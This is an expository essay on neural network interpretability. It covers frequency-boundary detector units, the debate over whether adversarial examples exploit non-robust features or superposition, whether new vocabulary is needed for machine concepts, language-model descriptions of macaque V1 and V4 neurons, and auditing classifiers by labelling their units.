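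The synthesised images always contained a contrast between fine and coarse detail, even when the researchers rewarded variety. The researchers then drew patterns with fine stripes on one side and broad stripes on the other, varying the angle of the boundary and the difference in stripe width. Each unit responded to only a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The researchers used the weights to work out how the network builds these units. All fifteen detectors had their strongest connections to the same two groups of units in the previous layer, one for fine detail and one for coarse detail. To check this, the researchers used a mathematical method that looks for a few shared patterns in a large table of weights. It found two combinations of units, one responding to fine stripes and the other to broad ones, mostly regardless of angle. Each detector adds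 fine detail and subtracts coarse detail on one side, and does the reverse on the other.

For example, suppose the left side of an image has a fine-detail score of 3 and a coarse-detail score of 0, and the right side has the opposite. A detector for fine detail on the left and coarse detail on the right gets (3 − 0) + (3 − 0) = 6. If both sides have fine detail, it gets (3 − 0) + (0 − 3) = 0, so it doesn't respond to a uniformly detailed surface.

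Of the 20 units in the next layer, 3b, that draw on the detectors most strongly, eight help to detect boundaries. The detectors can also help a later unit by inhibiting it, because the absence of a change in detail suggests that a surface continues.

After this work, "high-low frequency detector" was a fair name, and everyone who has read the explanation can use it. Before it, people lacked the idea that a contrast between sharp and blurred regions might be a visual feature in its own right. They already had all the words in the name, and photographers had a word, "bokeh", for the look of the blurred regions that often activate these units.

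This shows that a unit that is baffling at first can turn out to have a simple explanation, but not that most do, because researchers write articles about the units they eventually understand. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 80% of InceptionV1's early layers. The rest could have included features that needed more study, units that respond to unrelated things, and features that nobody would ever name. Olah also raised the possibility that researchers never notice some features because each is only a small part of many units' activity.

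### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that help identify their contents but are invisible to people. They started from adversarial examples, in which a change too faint for a person to see can make a network call a dog a cat. They proposed that the change alters a pattern that really helps tell cats from dogs, whereas many researchers had treated the error as a malfunction.

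They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

A useful feature is also robust if it still points the right way, on average, after the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

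Suppose the shape of the ears has an average of 0.8, and the worst small change lowers it to 0.7. The average is still positive, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern in the pixels might have an average of 0.3 that a small change can lower to −0.7. The pattern normally helps, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the network for using both features.

To test whether such patterns are useful by themselves, the researchers took each photograph in a training set and chose a different class for it at random. For a photograph of a dog, the class might be "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as "cat", then relabelled it "cat". Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

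In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so every image of a dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats, and would get dogs wrong in the test.

| Training photographs | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
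| Altered, new label set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The faint changes must contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs, and the new networks must have learned it. In the version with random labels, a little useful visible information might have leaked into the altered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh found this could account for a small amount of accuracy. The second version is stronger evidence because visible information in it would lower the score.

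The experiment tested whole networks and didn't identify any unit that responds to an invisible pattern. A feature is non-robust by definition if a small change can reverse it, so people may still be able to see it. For example, a network might measure the fineness of a dog's fur in a way that is easy to upset, even though people can see whether fur is fine.

### Are they features at all?

Several later papers challenge or qualify this account. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything useful, so apparently not all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the broader claim that non-robust patterns are real features, but agrees that they look like meaningless noise to people.

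*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of that noise consists of small patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely tied to visible features, unlike patterns that are just quirks of a dataset. For instance, a few pixels from the edge of a dog's ear might look like noise when spread over a picture of a cat. If so, some non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples make them seem.

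People can sometimes predict how a classifier will label an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give each image. For most of the adversarial images, they did much better than chance. This doesn't apply to changes too faint to see, but it shows that adversarial changes aren't always imperceptible. The paper also distinguishes two reasons people might miss a pattern. Their eyesight might not be sharp enough, or they might be unable to make sense of fine detail scattered across a whole image.

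In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that invisible features aren't needed to explain adversarial examples. In superposition, activating one feature slightly affects others, so an attacker can cause a large change by nudging many features at once. Suppose "cat" overlaps with each of 500 other features by 0.03. Nudging one of them by 0.1 changes the reading for "cat" by only 0.003, but nudging all 500 by that amount changes it by 1.5. The altered pixels would look like noise because they contain faint traces of hundreds of unrelated patterns, each of which might have an ordinary name.

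Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the relabelling experiment. They suggest that the faint changes carry mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn from them. This is compatible with the accuracy figures, but it would mean that the information comes from many familiar features rather than from a single feature with no human name.

Their best evidence comes from small artificial networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. The researchers varied how rarely each feature occurred, which controls how much the network uses superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs with opposite directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged as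 well as on the amount of superposition.

In a real classifier, ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether resistance to attacks affects superposition, not the reverse. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately when the network had learned to resist stronger attacks, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. They say they have no other explanation for the improvement, but a network that ignores faint detail could have simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct with or without superposition. They accept that superposition may not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

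*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, published later in 2025, reports theoretical and experimental evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. It also reports that correlations in the data affect how the features overlap, so Ilyas and colleagues could be right that the vulnerability starts with patterns in the photographs, and Gorton and Lewis could be right about what happens to those patterns inside the network. The relabelling experiment remains good evidence that networks can use information that people overlook, but whether that information consists of features with no human name is still unsettled.

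### Do people need new words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will have to invent words for the concepts that machines use. The paper is mainly about language models, but its argument would apply equally to image classifiers.

One argument that some features have no human name starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ in detail. The premise is assumed rather than proved, but examples from games illustrate it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

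They next assume that understanding a machine requires discussing its concepts at a useful level of detail. A list of every weight is exact but too detailed to use, while a remark such as "it values position over material" is too vague to predict much. Ordinary words usually fall between these extremes.

They then argue that existing words serve this purpose badly. If researchers find a unit that follows the mood of a text and call it a "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. Describing the unit without that word might take a paragraph every time. A new word would be short, would combine with other words, and would remind people that the machine's concept may differ from theirs. A unit that seems to detect snouts could be called a "snout-M" unit, with the M for "machine", until someone had shown that it responded to snouts.

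The most direct objection is that people can describe new things with old words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may always be possible, though it might be long and awkward, like having to explain what a house is every time one wants to mention a house. The comparison is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the concession weakens the claim in the title. If a long description is always available, the existing vocabulary is adequate but inefficient.

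Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap is more likely to widen than close as machines improve and can do things that people can't. They add that people still can't reason about adversarial examples. They also argue that a complete map of a network's circuits wouldn't remove the need for new words, because biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and the map alone didn't enable them to understand the worm.

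Coining a word also makes sense only if there is one thing to name. A word for the unit that responds to cats and cars would make two patterns sound like a single mysterious concept. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word still has to be explained. The grandmasters had to learn the chess concepts before they could use them. Similarly, a name for high-low frequency detectors would have helped little before researchers had worked out what the units did, and by then a phrase made of existing words was enough.

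### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

If visual features often could not be described in ordinary language, descriptions of what cells in an animal's brain respond to should often fail. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using recordings from macaque V1, the primary visual cortex, and V4, a later area where cells respond to more complex combinations of shape, colour and texture.

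As in the mouse experiments, the researchers used a network that predicts each neuron's response to any image. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through it and selected the 15 that should activate each neuron most. For each neuron that is normally somewhat active, they also selected the 15 that should suppress it most. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro described each selected photograph in detail, then summarised what each set had in common. An image generator drew new pictures from each summary. Because exact positions and angles are hard to specify in words, a program then rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.

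A description of what activates a neuron passed if the best new picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of the photographs. A description of what suppresses it passed if the predicted response was among the weakest 5%. As a control, the researchers rotated, resized and shifted random photographs in the same way.

| Area and type of description | Neurons tested | Passed | Passed with random photographs |
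|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what activates the neuron | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, what suppresses it | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, what activates the neuron | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, what suppresses it | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions for V1 included edges at particular angles and fine or coarse stripes, which neuroscientists already knew about. Those for V4 included combinations such as a glossy round shape with a bright highlight, surrounded by skin. English has no single word for most of these, but the phrases were good enough to produce pictures that should strongly activate the neurons.

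The weak result for suppression in V1 is the main exception. Lad and colleagues suggest that ordinary words may be too coarse to specify exact angles and stripe widths, or that the image generator may not draw them precisely. Many different kinds of image might also suppress the same neuron, so no single description would cover them.

The researchers also kept only neurons whose responses the network predicted well, which were 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. The excluded neurons were not tested, so the descriptions of what activates a neuron passed for about 81% of all recorded V1 neurons and about half of those in V4. The hardest neurons to predict may also be the hardest to describe.

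A description can pass the test and still be too narrow, like "beagle's snout" in the earlier example. Lad and colleagues found that one V4 neuron responded to eye-like shapes against backgrounds of many colours, but the generated pictures didn't capture that variety. They also tested whether neurons with similar descriptions had similar activity. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. It rose to 0.52 and 0.62 when they used a vision network to compare the images that activated each neuron most, so the descriptions left out a good deal of information.

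All the results come from the predictive networks, and nobody showed the new pictures to a monkey. The language model, the image generator and the predictive networks had probably all learned from similar photographs. Lad and colleagues accept that this overlap could make the descriptions look better than they are, although the random photographs had the same advantage and rarely passed.

The V4 results also provide little evidence about imperceptible patterns, because the network that predicted V4 responses was built on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. According to Ilyas and colleagues, such training discourages a network from using those patterns. The study is good evidence that short phrases can capture what most of the tested neurons respond to most strongly, but it can't show that phrases would work as well for an ordinary classifier without that training.

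### Auditing a classifier with a word list

An auditor might label every unit in a medical classifier with the best match from a list of words, then check the labels for things that shouldn't affect a diagnosis, such as a hospital's watermark. The auditor would miss any unit whose pattern isn't on the list. Leaving that unit blank avoids a misleading label, but it doesn't show that the unit is harmless.

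A wrong name for a feature can be worse than no name. Laina and colleagues found one group of photographs that seemed to share felt fabric and another that seemed to share a black circle. Their captioning program labeled the first "tennis ball" and the second "cup of coffee". An auditor who trusted the first label would test the classifier on tennis balls and probably never try a felt hat.

Adding phrases to the list, or having a program write new ones, would solve much of this problem. If a pattern is still hard to describe, the auditor can show people some examples and test whether they can pick out new examples. If they can, the auditor knows that the unit responds to something recognisable and can investigate it, using the unit's synthesised image in place of a name. If nobody can, the unit may need the kind of study that explained high-low frequency detectors.

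If people can't see a pattern, a longer list or better pictures won't reveal it. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to make explanations look natural, including the 2017 method of feature visualisation, can hide patterns that a network uses. The random shifts that remove speckle from a synthesised image could also remove the pattern that activated the unit. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

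An auditor can test whether invisible patterns matter by making faint changes to photographs and counting how many of the classifier's answers change. Another test is to remove every named unit and measure the classifier's accuracy. If it remains accurate, the unnamed units must carry much of the information it needs. A large drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a named unit may also respond to something its name leaves out.
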